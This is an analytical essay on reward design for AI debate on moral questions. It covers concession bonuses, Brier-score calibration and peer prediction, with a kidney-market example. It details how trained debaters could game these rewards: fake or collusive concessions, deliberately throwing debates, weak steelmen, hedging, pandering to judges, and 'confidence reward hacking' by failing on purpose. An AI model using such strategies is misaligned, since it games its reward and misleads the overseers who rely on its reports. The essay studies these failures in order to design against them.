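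People sometimes approve of an AI system's account of their views. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a system write a statement of a group's shared position from its members' individual opinions, then revise it after the members criticized it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. However, the system's task was to find common ground, and nobody had rewarded it for defeating any participant.

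### Charity as a way to persuade

Psychologists have studied the effect of mentioning the other side since the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949), in *Experiments on Mass Communication*, played American soldiers one of two radio programs arguing that the war with Japan would be long. One gave only arguments for this view, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. Neither was better overall, but the two-sided program worked better on soldiers who had initially disagreed, and the one-sided program worked better on those who had already agreed.

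A two-sided message also makes listeners less likely to be swayed by a later reply. In an experiment Lumsdaine and Janis published in 1953, students heard a program arguing that the Soviet Union would not have large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. The one-sided and two-sided versions were about equally persuasive at first. Among students who then heard the opposing case, the net share who had moved toward the program's position was 2% for the one-sided version and 61% for the two-sided one.

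Whether the speaker answers an objection also matters. In a 1999 review of many such experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised objections and refuted them were more persuasive than messages that ignored them. Except in advertising, messages that raised objections without answering them were less persuasive than messages that ignored them. The average differences were small.

A two-sided case should help Debater A because its judge starts out opposed to the market and its opponent is certain to reply. A debater trained only to win may therefore learn to raise objections politely and rebut them, even without a bonus for charity. This would look like charity to a judge marking fairness, and the marks would partly reward a persuasive technique. Participants in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues made a similar mistake when they rated the misleading system as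 more collaborative than the accurate one.

Raising an objection in order to refute it is useful to the judge, who might not have thought of it, but it is not a concession. Only opposing claims that the speaker leaves unrefuted at the end of the debate should count as concessions. O'Keefe's review suggests that these usually make the speaker less persuasive.

### Concessions that give nothing away

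If debaters get a flat bonus for each concession, they will concede points that do not matter. B might grant that the surgeons would be skilled, or that A's concern for patients is sincere. Designers can prevent this by basing the bonus on how far a concession moves the judge's credence against the speaker. They can estimate this shift in log-odds by leaving the concession out for some judges, as with A's dialysis story. B's concession about transplants scores 0.20 on this measure, and its remark about surgeons scores about zero.

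The test needs many judges. If judges' final log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible on a divisive question, the difference between two groups of n judges has a standard error of √(2/n). Each group then needs about 200 judges for a concession worth 0.20 to be twice the standard error. Designers could run the test on a sample of debates and predict the results for the rest, with the same risk of gaming as for delayed verdicts.

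Rewarding debaters for damaging their own case can also give them a reason to throw the debate. If the bonus is 1.2 times the movement against the speaker, B gains 0.04 on its honest concession. But B could also announce that the market is plainly right. If that moved the judge from 0.55 to 0.95, B would lose 2.74 and earn a bonus of 3.29, so it would gain by throwing the debate. Capping the bonus at 0.5 turns this gain into a loss of 2.24. A neutral checker should also confirm that any factual claim a debater concedes is true, or debaters will collect the bonus by admitting to errors they did not make.

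A subtler trick is to exaggerate first and retreat later. A could claim that a market would abolish waiting lists, then admit that it would only shorten them. The admission earns a bonus because the judge favors A less than in a comparison transcript where the exaggeration stands. The comparison transcript should therefore leave out both the exaggeration and the retreat.

Debaters can also trade concessions. A model that plays both sides can learn a convention in which each side gives up a prepared point, even if the two copies don't communicate during the debate. Both sides gain if the bonuses are added to the ordinary reward. If each debater's bonus is instead taken from its opponent's reward, the bonuses for equal concessions cancel and neither side gains from the trade. But A then loses reward when B concedes, even if A's good argument led to the concession. With a bonus of 0.20, A would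 gain nothing from winning the point about transplants. A smaller transfer leaves A some of the gain, and B may still concede if A was likely to prove the point anyway.

A debater can also cheat by writing a steelman that is weak on the most important points. B could warmly describe the lives saved and the value of free choice, but leave out the public agency that answers B's main objection. Many supporters of A's position would approve the statement because nothing in it is wrong. Designers can detect the omission by showing fresh judges either B's steelman or A's own case. If the steelman moves them from 0.30 to 0.40 and A's case moves them from 0.30 to 0.55, the steelman has 0.44/1.05, or about 42%, of the force of the original, measured in log odds.

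The opponent, A, would be the best person to spot what is missing from B's steelman, but A has no reason to certify it if B then earns a reward at A's expense. A can reject every version. Making rejection risky would help. If A rejects the steelman, A has to write its own version, and a panel of people who support the market compares the two without knowing who wrote which. B loses the bonus if they prefer A's version, but keeps it if they prefer B's, in which case A is penalized. A then has a reason to accept a good steelman and to reject one with a serious gap. Supporters can also overlook a gap, so A should be free to point it out to them.

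### False balance

When one answer to a question is much better than the others, rewarding charity might make the question look closer than it is. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Each of these articles might have seemed fair, but together they misrepresented what climate scientists thought.

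Moral questions can be just as lopsided. Suppose the debate is about whether hospitals may take kidneys from prisoners without their consent. The debater arguing against this has very little to concede. If it earns a bonus for each concession, it will search for doubts to express, and a judge who sees two equally modest debaters may conclude that the question is open.

A debater can't work out which claims deserve a concession by aiming for the political middle, because the middle moves whenever the parties do. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six language models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. When researchers compared the texts with the parties' positions, all the models except Grok usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, which may be sensible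 for a chatbot during an election campaign.

Supporters of charity can answer that describing a view fairly does not imply that it is likely to be right. This is true of steelmen, and a judge who rejects the best case for taking prisoners' kidneys has a better-supported verdict than one who rejects a caricature. The answer is less convincing for concessions, because a debater who concedes a point is claiming that the point is good.

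For that reason, it seems better to penalize debaters for denying points their opponents have established than to reward them for every point they concede. This means raising h in the bonus formula. With c at 0.20 and q at 0.5, an h of 0.30 makes conceding worthwhile for B even without a bonus, and a debater with nothing true to concede loses nothing by standing firm. A penalty can't get debaters to reveal weaknesses that only they know about, so designers would still need the capped bonus for those. A debater that has given the strongest version of the other side should also be free to add that that side is still almost certainly wrong.

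## Rewarding calibrated moral uncertainty

When a debater calls the other side almost certainly wrong, it is reporting its own confidence, which designers can score. In the kidney case, Debater A states a credence of 0.9 that the country should permit the market, and Debater B states 0.4. Someone who later takes advice from the trained model needs to know how far to rely on it, and they can't tell if the model always sounds certain. The aim is calibration, which means that stated credences match how often the claims turn out true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives claims a credence of 0.7, about 70% of them turn out true.

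### Doubts about facts, theories and cases

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the nets would do, she may not know whether she has to buy them, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Moral uncertainty is this kind of doubt, which remains even when the facts are known. MacAskill and colleagues represent it as a set of credences in moral theories, which can be complete systems such as utilitarianism or single principles such as the claim that killing is no worse than letting die.

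Debater B can be unsure about the kidney market in three ways. It can be unsure of a fact, such as whether payment would increase the number of transplants. It can be unsure whether the right moral theory considers only people's welfare or also forbids deals that poverty forces on someone. It can also be sure of a theory but unsure how it applies. For example, it might be sure that exploitation is always wrong but unsure whether a fixed price with lifelong medical care exploits the seller.

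Suppose B gives a credence of 0.5 to the welfare theory and 0.5 to the theory about forced deals. Under the welfare theory, B thinks the market has a 0.7 chance of being permissible, because it is fairly sure that more patients would live. Under the other theory, B puts the chance at 0.1, because it sees only a small chance that strict safeguards would make a poor seller's consent good enough. B's overall credence is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. Another debater might also reach 0.40 by being certain of the welfare theory but doubting that more patients would live. If a trial showed that the market saved lives, that debater should move to about 1, but B should move only to 0.55. Designers should therefore ask debaters for the credences behind their overall figure, so that they can test whether the overall figure changes as those credences imply.

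Some philosophers deny that a moral credence is a degree of belief. Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses something closer to a desire. MacAskill and colleagues press Michael Smith's objection that a desire has only one strength, which cannot represent both how sure a person is and how important the matter is. For example, a person can be nearly certain that one consideration matters slightly and doubtful that another matters enormously. *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli, 2012) argues that some versions of expressivism can meet the objection. *Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes that moral doubt is holding conflicting attitudes toward the same thing. On James Lenman's account, to wonder whether selling organs is wrong is to wonder whether an improved version of oneself would disapprove of it.

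A designer would be scoring something different under each reading. If 0.4 measures how torn someone is, nothing except perhaps their own behavior could show that it is too high or too low. On Lenman's reading, 0.4 is a forecast of an idealized judge's verdict, which nobody can observe.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a credence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

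S = (c − o)²,

where c is the stated credence and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to a claim scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the claim has probability p. If they report c, they expect a score of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when c equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Scoring by absolute distance, |c − o|, is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.4 but only 0.40 for reporting 0.

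Designers can reward debaters based on the difference between their scores, so that r_A = S_B − S_A and r_B = −r_A. Each debater still does best by reporting honestly, as long as neither can change the outcome or the other's score.

### What could stand in for the outcome

A moral question has no observed outcome o. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a language model can't supply one for itself either, because measuring calibration requires an external source of truth. MacAskill and colleagues add a difficulty specific to ethics, which is that fundamental moral truths hold necessarily, so there is no series of cases in which utilitarianism is true 70% of the time. They suggest using changes of mind as a rough substitute. Someone who claims to be 99% confident in utilitarianism but is an egalitarian a year later was probably overconfident.

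Designers of a debate would need a substitute too, and the choice decides who wins. This table gives the Brier scores for the kidney case, with a third debater who says 0.5 whatever the question:

| What counts as the outcome | Debater A (0.9) | Debater B (0.4) | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the day: permit | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Judge's verdict three weeks later: forbid | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
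| Majority of the deliberating panel: forbid | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| One panel member drawn at random (expected score) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Computing the Brier score against the judge's verdict on the day makes it another reward for persuasion. The debaters can influence the later verdict too, and that verdict depends on one person whose credence of 0.45 is barely on the "forbid" side. A panel of a hundred people who deliberate also shows how opinion divides, which is informative in itself.

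Treating the panel's majority as the outcome discards that information. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that predicts exactly how people's votes divide on every question. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is always scored as correct, but its confidence is well below 100% because people disagree. The standard measure of calibration therefore rates it as badly underconfident. They tested this on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with a hundred votes on each, and the perfect predictor had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary model. In the kidney case, a debater who knew that 60 of the 100 would oppose the market could improve its score from 0.16 to 0 by claiming to be certain.

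Drawing one member at random removes this incentive. Forty of the hundred would permit the market, so the expected score is (c − 0.4)² + 0.24. That gives 0.49 for Debater A, 0.24 for Debater B and 0.25 for the debater who always says 0.5.

Only the factual claims in a moral argument have real outcomes to score against. Iran has a legal, regulated market in kidneys, so debaters could state credences about what has happened to sellers and waiting lists there, and a checker could look up the answers. If Debater A gives 0.95 to a claim about sellers' health that turns out to be false, its squared error is 0.90, regardless of what anyone thinks of the market.

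Testing a debater's confidence on factual questions tests its moral confidence only indirectly. In arguing for moral humility, MacAskill and colleagues cite studies in which people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and infer that people are probably overconfident in ethics too. That is a sensible inference about people in general, but a particular debater could be careful about facts such as the length of waiting lists and still be dogmatic about moral questions such as consent.

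### Why hedging costs so little

Debater B's score on the kidney question is the best anyone could expect, but it is only 0.01 better than the score of the debater who always says 0.5, which requires no knowledge of kidneys, ethics or the panel.

The gap is also hard to detect. If one randomly drawn panel member voted on each question, designers would need nearly 400 similar questions before a difference of 0.01 was twice its standard error. Using all hundred members' votes would reduce this to about four questions, but that is still nearly 400 votes.

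Calibration alone cannot separate the two debaters. Suppose that 40% of the panel says yes to half of the questions and 60% says yes to the rest. A debater who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the randomly drawn members say yes overall. A debater who says 0.4 and 0.6 in the right places is also perfectly calibrated, but has resolution as well, meaning that its different numbers correspond to different rates of yes. The Brier score already rewards resolution, here by the same 0.01. If the panel's shares were 10% and 90%, the reward would be 0.16. The score therefore distinguishes knowledge from hedging on lopsided questions, but barely does so on the contested questions that are worth debating.

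Designers could add an extra reward for resolution. Doubling its weight would double the gap to 0.02, which matters if the debater is weighing calibration against other rewards, but it would also double the noise. A bonus for credences far from 0.5 would make debaters exaggerate. For example, if the bonus were half the squared distance from 0.5, a debater who believed 0.4 would do best to say 0.3. A bonus based on how outcomes differ between groups of questions given the same credence avoids this, because it ignores which credence each group was given. But a debater could then give every question a slightly different credence, such as 0.401 or 0.402, so that each group contained a single outcome and looked perfectly sorted. Rounding credences to the nearest tenth and scoring large batches would prevent most of that.

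### How sure AI systems say they are

Language models have tended toward the opposite fault, overconfidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, which they wrote without seeing their opponents', to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or higher, although the two should add up to 100%. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, they ended at 57.1%.

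College debaters in an earlier study were similar, putting their own chances of winning at 65% on average. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise in their confidence during the debate to about 3 percentage points. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the results measure confidence about winning, not about what is right. But a model may well become more confident in its position after arguing for it, so designers should ask for its credence before the debate, or ask a copy that didn't take part.

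Training can correct overconfidence on questions with known answers. The usual training for reasoning rewards a model only for correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward for being right. On questions that required combining several documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after the usual training, while accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap rose to 0.21, still below the 0.46 after the usual training. If calibration carries over this imperfectly between factual questions, designers shouldn't expect it to carry over well to moral ones.

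The reward for correct answers is essential. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. A model can get a perfect Brier score by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, because that answer is certain to be wrong. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It also appeared when they kept the reward for correct answers but gave the Brier score twice the weight. The expected reward for a model with a chance p of being right is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose. On the hardest questions in one set, accuracy was 10%, compared with 21% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², so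 the model never gains by failing on purpose.

A debater can't use this trick on the kidney question, because the designers fix the claim. But it could do something similar with factual claims by filling its speech with safe ones, such as that kidneys filter blood, and giving each a credence of 0.99. Letting the opponent choose which claims to score would help, since the opponent will pick the weakest.

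On moral questions, researchers have mostly measured whether models are undecided where people are. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models the same choices between two patients that people had faced in earlier experiments. People picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. The models also hardly ever chose to flip a coin, which people did fairly often. After training on people's choices, four smaller models expressed indecision more often, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

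Repeated choices are an imperfect measure of credence, because a model with only 0.55 credence in favor of one patient may still pick that patient every time. Asking for a number can also produce an answer that is hard to interpret. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes a small model's response to a trolley problem, in which someone must choose whom a runaway trolley kills. The model responded that there is no one right answer and gave this a confidence of 8, close to the 9 it gave an unqualified recommendation. The 8 may have reflected confidence that the question has no single answer, or it may have meant very little. Designers should ask for a credence in a stated claim, such as "the country should permit the market", instead of asking how confident the model is.

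*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger et al., 2025) uses 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum to compare the share of commenters who found the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. The two shares were close when commenters nearly all agreed, but differed by about 0.3 on the most contested dilemmas, even for a mixed group of models. If a debater used the model's shares as its credences on those dilemmas, the error would add at least 0.09 to its Brier score. Always saying 0.5 would add 0.01 or less on a question that splits people 60 to 40 or closer. A model asked directly to forecast the split might do better, but these figures suggest that a debater in training would learn to hedge on every question long before it learned to predict a panel.

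AI systems are a doubtful replacement for a panel of human judges. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on 88–89% of moral judgments but often chose different moral grounds for them. A panel of such models would tend to agree with people on easy cases and disagree with them on cases where a debater's uncertainty matters.

### Confident words and modest numbers

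How judges react to stated confidence depends on whether they ever learn who was right. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, mock jurors found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. But once jurors learned of an error, it hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. In a moral debate nobody exposes the error, so the confident debater keeps its advantage.

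Admitting doubt also reduces an AI's influence. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that people answering medical questions were less likely to agree with an AI search tool when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People's own answers also became more accurate, but a debater whose reward depends on the verdict would learn to drop such phrases.

A debater can earn the calibration reward and still sway the judge by reporting an uncertain credence but arguing with confidence. Debater B could enter 0.4 on the form, for example, and tell the judge that no decent society would allow the market. To catch this, designers can show the speech without the number to a few readers and ask what credence its author seems to have. If they guess 0.05, B has misled the judge about its own view, and designers can use the squared gap, about 0.12, as a penalty. This is fair only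 if debaters may admit doubt while defending their assigned side, so the instructions should say that they may.

It is harder to tell whether the number itself is sincere. When Prasad and Nguyen made the models' bets public, about a fifth of the bets with a figure in the model's private notes didn't match that figure. Designers could measure how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers before it writes anything. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several such measures correlate with disagreement among people, even though the models and the people rarely chose the same answers. A debater that says 0.5 to everything while its probabilities are concentrated on one answer is probably hedging. However, if such a measure became part of the reward, training would change the measure too.

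The most serious form of gaming follows from the formula. A proper scoring rule rewards debaters for reporting their honest belief about whatever outcome the designers use, which here is a panel member's opinion. Suppose Debater A has a credence of 0.9 that the market should be permitted but expects only 40% of the panel to agree. Reporting 0.9 carries an expected penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.24 for reporting 0.4, so A will report the panel's expected view as its own. If the outcome is the judge's verdict, A will pander to the judge by reporting the judge's expected view instead.

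### The moral reformer

Scoring debaters on calibration to a panel's judgments rewards conformity. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. A debater who gave a credence of 0.95 in 1958 to the claim that such marriages were acceptable would have had an expected Brier score of 0.87 against a randomly chosen American, where lower is better. A debater who gave 0.04 would have scored 0.04. Against the public of 2021, a credence of 0.95 would have scored 0.06, and a credence of 0.04 would have scored 0.87.

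Models may already tend to conform to a group. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found that they weighed evidence from a group fairly rationally when they were reasonably sure of an answer, but relied on it too heavily when they were very uncertain. Rewarding models for matching the panel would strengthen this tendency on the questions where an independent view is most useful.

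Defenders of the panel can reply that its members deliberate, unlike people answering a poll. They hear the reformer's arguments and can change their minds, so the reformer has to predict opinion after a good discussion rather than existing prejudice. The reply has some force, but how much depends on the panel. A few days of discussion in 1958 would surely have changed some minds, but it is hard to believe that they would have moved opinion most of the way to 94%. Waiting for the views of later generations would test the reformer better, but they would come too late to use in training.

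Most people who are sure that everyone else is wrong about morality are not reformers. A rule that did not penalize certainty in a view almost no one else holds would benefit many cranks for each abolitionist. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when equally thoughtful people disagree about a moral issue, each should become less confident, and a reformer who has heard the panel's reasons should presumably give them some weight. That is a reason to move from 0.95 to perhaps 0.8, but the Brier score would reward the reformer for moving all the way to 0.04.

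A better solution is to ask each debater for both its own credence and its forecast of the panel, and to score only the forecast. The reformer of 1958 could then answer 0.95 and 0.04 without being penalized for disagreeing with the panel. The factual claims behind a debater's credence could still be scored, as could whether its parts add up, but the credence itself would go unscored unless designers found a way to score moral answers without an outcome. The judge would still learn from it that the reformer knowingly disagreed with nearly everyone. That makes its 0.95 better evidence of an independent view than the same number from a debater who expected the panel to agree.

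## Scoring moral claims against other people's answers

Designers can't check a moral answer against an outcome, but they can compare it with other people's answers. The simplest such rule is output agreement, which rewards two people if they independently give the same answer. It needs no answer key, but it rewards people for giving the answer they expect from the majority, so anyone with an unusual view does better by hiding it.

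Suppose the hundred people who deliberate about the kidney market all know that either 40% or 10% of them ended up in favor, and consider the two figures equally likely. A supporter treats their own view as evidence for the higher figure, since supporters are four times as common if it is right. By Bayes's rule, the supporter gives that figure a probability of 0.8, and so expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of the panel to favor the market. An opponent gives it a probability of 0.4 and expects 22%. Under output agreement, the supporter has a 34% chance of being paid for saying "permit" and a 66% chance for saying "forbid".

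### Paying for information

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better rule in 2005, called peer prediction. The name now covers a family of methods that score an answer by how well it helps predict other people's answers. In the original version, the designer turns each answer into a forecast of what another person will say, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The designer forecasts a 0.34 chance that the next person will say "permit" if the supporter says "permit", and a 0.22 chance if the supporter says "forbid". The supporter believes 0.34 is right, so they expect a better score from the honest answer.

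But the designer has to know the figures 0.34 and 0.22 in advance, which means knowing what the panel believed before anyone answered. Nobody has that knowledge about a new moral question. In 2004 Drazen Prelec had already published a method that does without it, the Bayesian truth serum. His laboratory at MIT describes it as a scoring system for people who cannot independently evaluate respondents' honesty or ability. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The respondent then receives the sum of two scores:

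information score = ln(x / y)

prediction score = Σ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ)

In the information score, x is the actual share of people who gave the respondent's answer, and y is the geometric mean of the shares that everyone predicted for it. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is a sum over all possible answers k, where pₖ is the share the respondent predicted for answer k and xₖ is the actual share. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores below zero. Designers can give the prediction score more or less weight.

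In the kidney case, 40 of the hundred people would permit the market, and everyone had predicted 25. "Permit" scores ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47 and "forbid" scores ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22, so the minority answer is surprisingly popular. Everyone made the same prediction error, which lowers each person's score by 0.05. Each supporter therefore totals 0.42 and each opponent −0.28. The panel's scores sum to zero, as they always do when the answer and prediction scores have equal weight.

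The next table shows what the supporter expects under each rule if they believe that support is either 40% or 10%.

| Rule | Says "permit" (honest) | Says "forbid" (dishonest) |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Peer prediction, logarithmic score | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Truth serum, information score | 0.17 | −0.12 |

An opponent also does better by being honest under the truth serum, with an expected 0.02 for "forbid" and −0.33 for "permit".

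### What the theorem assumes

Prelec proved that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under the truth serum. If everyone else answers honestly and predicts as well as they can, nobody expects to gain by doing otherwise. The proof assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. The supporter expected 34% support and the opponent 22%, so each thought the rest of the panel would underestimate how common their own view was. An honest answer is therefore the most likely to be surprisingly common.

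The invented panel doesn't fit this, because all hundred people predicted 25%. They would predict that before forming their own views, since it is halfway between 40% and 10%. Someone still certain of 25% when answering would expect a score of zero for either answer and have no reason to be honest. Designers should ask for the prediction and the answer together. Otherwise, an answer may be surprisingly popular only because deliberation changed people's minds. If the supporters had predicted 34% and the opponents 22%, the geometric mean would be about 26%, and "permit" would still be surprisingly popular.

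The theorem also assumes a population so large that no single person can noticeably change the averages. A hundred people is probably enough, and a later version of the serum works with as few as three when there are only two possible answers.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is the common prior, which requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide and to draw the same conclusion from the same answer. On moral questions, people's beliefs about what others think depend heavily on where they live and whom they talk to. Suppose a supporter of the market lives among opponents, expects only 15% support, and thinks the rest of the panel will predict 25%. This supporter expects to score ln(0.15/0.25) = −0.51 for answering "permit" and ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.13 for answering "forbid", and so expects a higher score from the serum for lying.

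### From honest answers to true ones

Even an honest panel can be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, argued that surprising popularity also indicates which answer is correct. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, and expected to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "no", therefore received more votes than people had predicted.

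Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but not which situation they are in, so their predictions of the share saying yes fall between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is 60%, which is below the average prediction but still enough for a majority vote to give the wrong answer. Weighting votes by confidence does not reliably help, and Prelec and colleagues proved that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

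They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted splits between 40% and 60%, which gave the method little chance to overturn the majority. It may have little chance on well-known moral controversies too, because people often have a fair idea of how opinion divides.

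The artworks show how the method can help experts. An average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, because they allowed for the fact that most art is cheap. A majority vote counted this shared caution again with each voter and was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular answer corrected for this by accepting a high price when about a quarter of the votes supported one.

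All 490 questions had known answers. The people who priced the artworks also said whether they liked each one and predicted how many others would, but Prelec and colleagues did not use those responses. Prelec and colleagues suggest applying the method to claims that nobody can verify, including disputes in law, history and public policy, but warn that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. The method works only if an answer attracts more support when it is true than when it is false. This condition plainly held for the Philadelphia question, but it is much harder to establish for claims about kidney markets.

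### What a surprisingly popular moral answer reveals

One objection is that, on a moral question, the method may reveal only what widely shared criteria imply. Suppose almost everyone on the panel thinks a market is acceptable as long as sellers end up no worse off, and a minority has read studies showing that this condition is met. The minority answers "permit" and expects to be outnumbered, like the people who knew about Harrisburg. Its answer is surprisingly popular because it is right about the sellers. The panel has then judged whether the market is permissible by the standard most members share, but it has not tested that standard.

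That would still be useful. Many moral disagreements depend partly on facts that few people know, or on consequences of a principle that few have worked out, and a majority vote can miss both. The objection is also much weaker if there are no moral truths beyond what people's shared standards imply. But anyone who thinks a whole society can be wrong should take it seriously, because a mistaken standard that everyone holds affects all the answers.

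Defenders can reply that panel members may have moral evidence as well as factual evidence. Someone who used to find organ sales disgusting, but gave up that reaction after thinking about it, understands why others still have it and can predict their answers. People who have never questioned the reaction may not realize that anyone has. This resembles the Philadelphia case, but someone converted by a bad argument also understands the view they left behind, and will predict just as accurately that most people still hold it. Knowing that one is in the minority therefore suggests that a person has thought about the alternative, but doesn't show that they reasoned well.

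The surprise can also come from a mistake about what other people think. If a widely seen documentary about organ trafficking changed nobody's mind, but everyone assumed it had changed other people's, predicted support for the market would fall while actual support stayed the same. "Permit" would become surprisingly popular even though nobody had learned anything relevant to the question.

Moral questions are especially prone to such mistakes because people hide unpopular views. In the Gallup polls on marriage between Black and white people, 4% approved in 1958. If Americans had predicted that 2% would approve, approval would have received an information score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the method would have selected it as the right answer. In 2021, 6% did not approve, and if Americans had predicted 3%, that answer would also have received 0.69. The score favors views that people conceal, whether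 they are early moral insights or old prejudices. In both cases the result would depend on a gap of two or three percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably with a panel of a hundred people.

Someone who regards kidney sales as purely a matter of taste can still use the truth serum, since Prelec designed it for subjective opinions. It would encourage people to report their tastes honestly. If an answer was surprisingly popular, meaning more common than people had predicted, that would show only that they had misjudged one another's tastes.

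### Tests with people

The evidence that the serum makes people more honest is mixed. Researchers usually don't explain the formula to participants. They say only that a published algorithm detects truthful answers and that the highest scorers will earn a bonus, so the results mostly show how people respond to that message. The most favorable evidence comes from experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017), in which people reported coin flips and dice rolls. The researchers knew what honest reports should look like on average, and the serum made the reports more honest.

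Philosophers who survey the public have no such benchmark. In an earlier study, Philipp Schoenegger found that the serum changed the pattern of answers to four of seven philosophical questions, and he recommended it to the field. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the test with 706 people in Britain. The questions included whether torture is permissible and when someone is morally responsible for an outcome. People who received the serum's instructions did not answer any of the seven questions significantly differently from people who received flat pay.

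The study could have missed small effects, and anonymous participants may have been honest anyway, leaving the serum nothing to correct. Schoenegger and Verheyen also found weak evidence that making predictions can change people's answers. Participants who predicted other people's answers alongside their own, with no bonus, answered one question, about the nature of truth, differently from the flat-pay group. Asking a kidney panel for predictions might therefore change the opinions the panel is meant to report.

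In a larger experiment, reported in *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how much they agreed with ten statements, such as the claim that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. They expected the serum to make people admit to more of these views, but average agreement was about 23 with the serum and 25 without it, on a scale from 10 to 50. Paying some participants a bonus halfway through, to show that the reward was real, made no difference.

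Neville and Williams suggest that participants may have given more respectable answers because they knew someone would examine them. They also admit that they may have misjudged which answers were respectable. Many people in a young, educated sample may see nothing shameful in agreeing that younger people are usually more productive at work, so disagreeing could have been the more honest and considered answer. As with the kidney market, the researchers had no independent record of what anyone thought.

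Designers can learn little about AI systems from these results. A person told that honesty is rewarded has to trust the researcher, whereas training adjusts a model to the scoring formula itself over many thousands of examples.

### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The source is the participant whose answer earns the score, and the target is another participant. A separate model, the expert, tries to predict the target's answer, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source's score is

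S = Σ_t Σ_j [log P_j(A_t | A_s) − log P_j(A_t)],

where A_s and A_t are the answers of the source and the target, and P_j is the probability given by expert j. The sum covers every target and every expert. Participants take turns as source and target without knowing which role they have.

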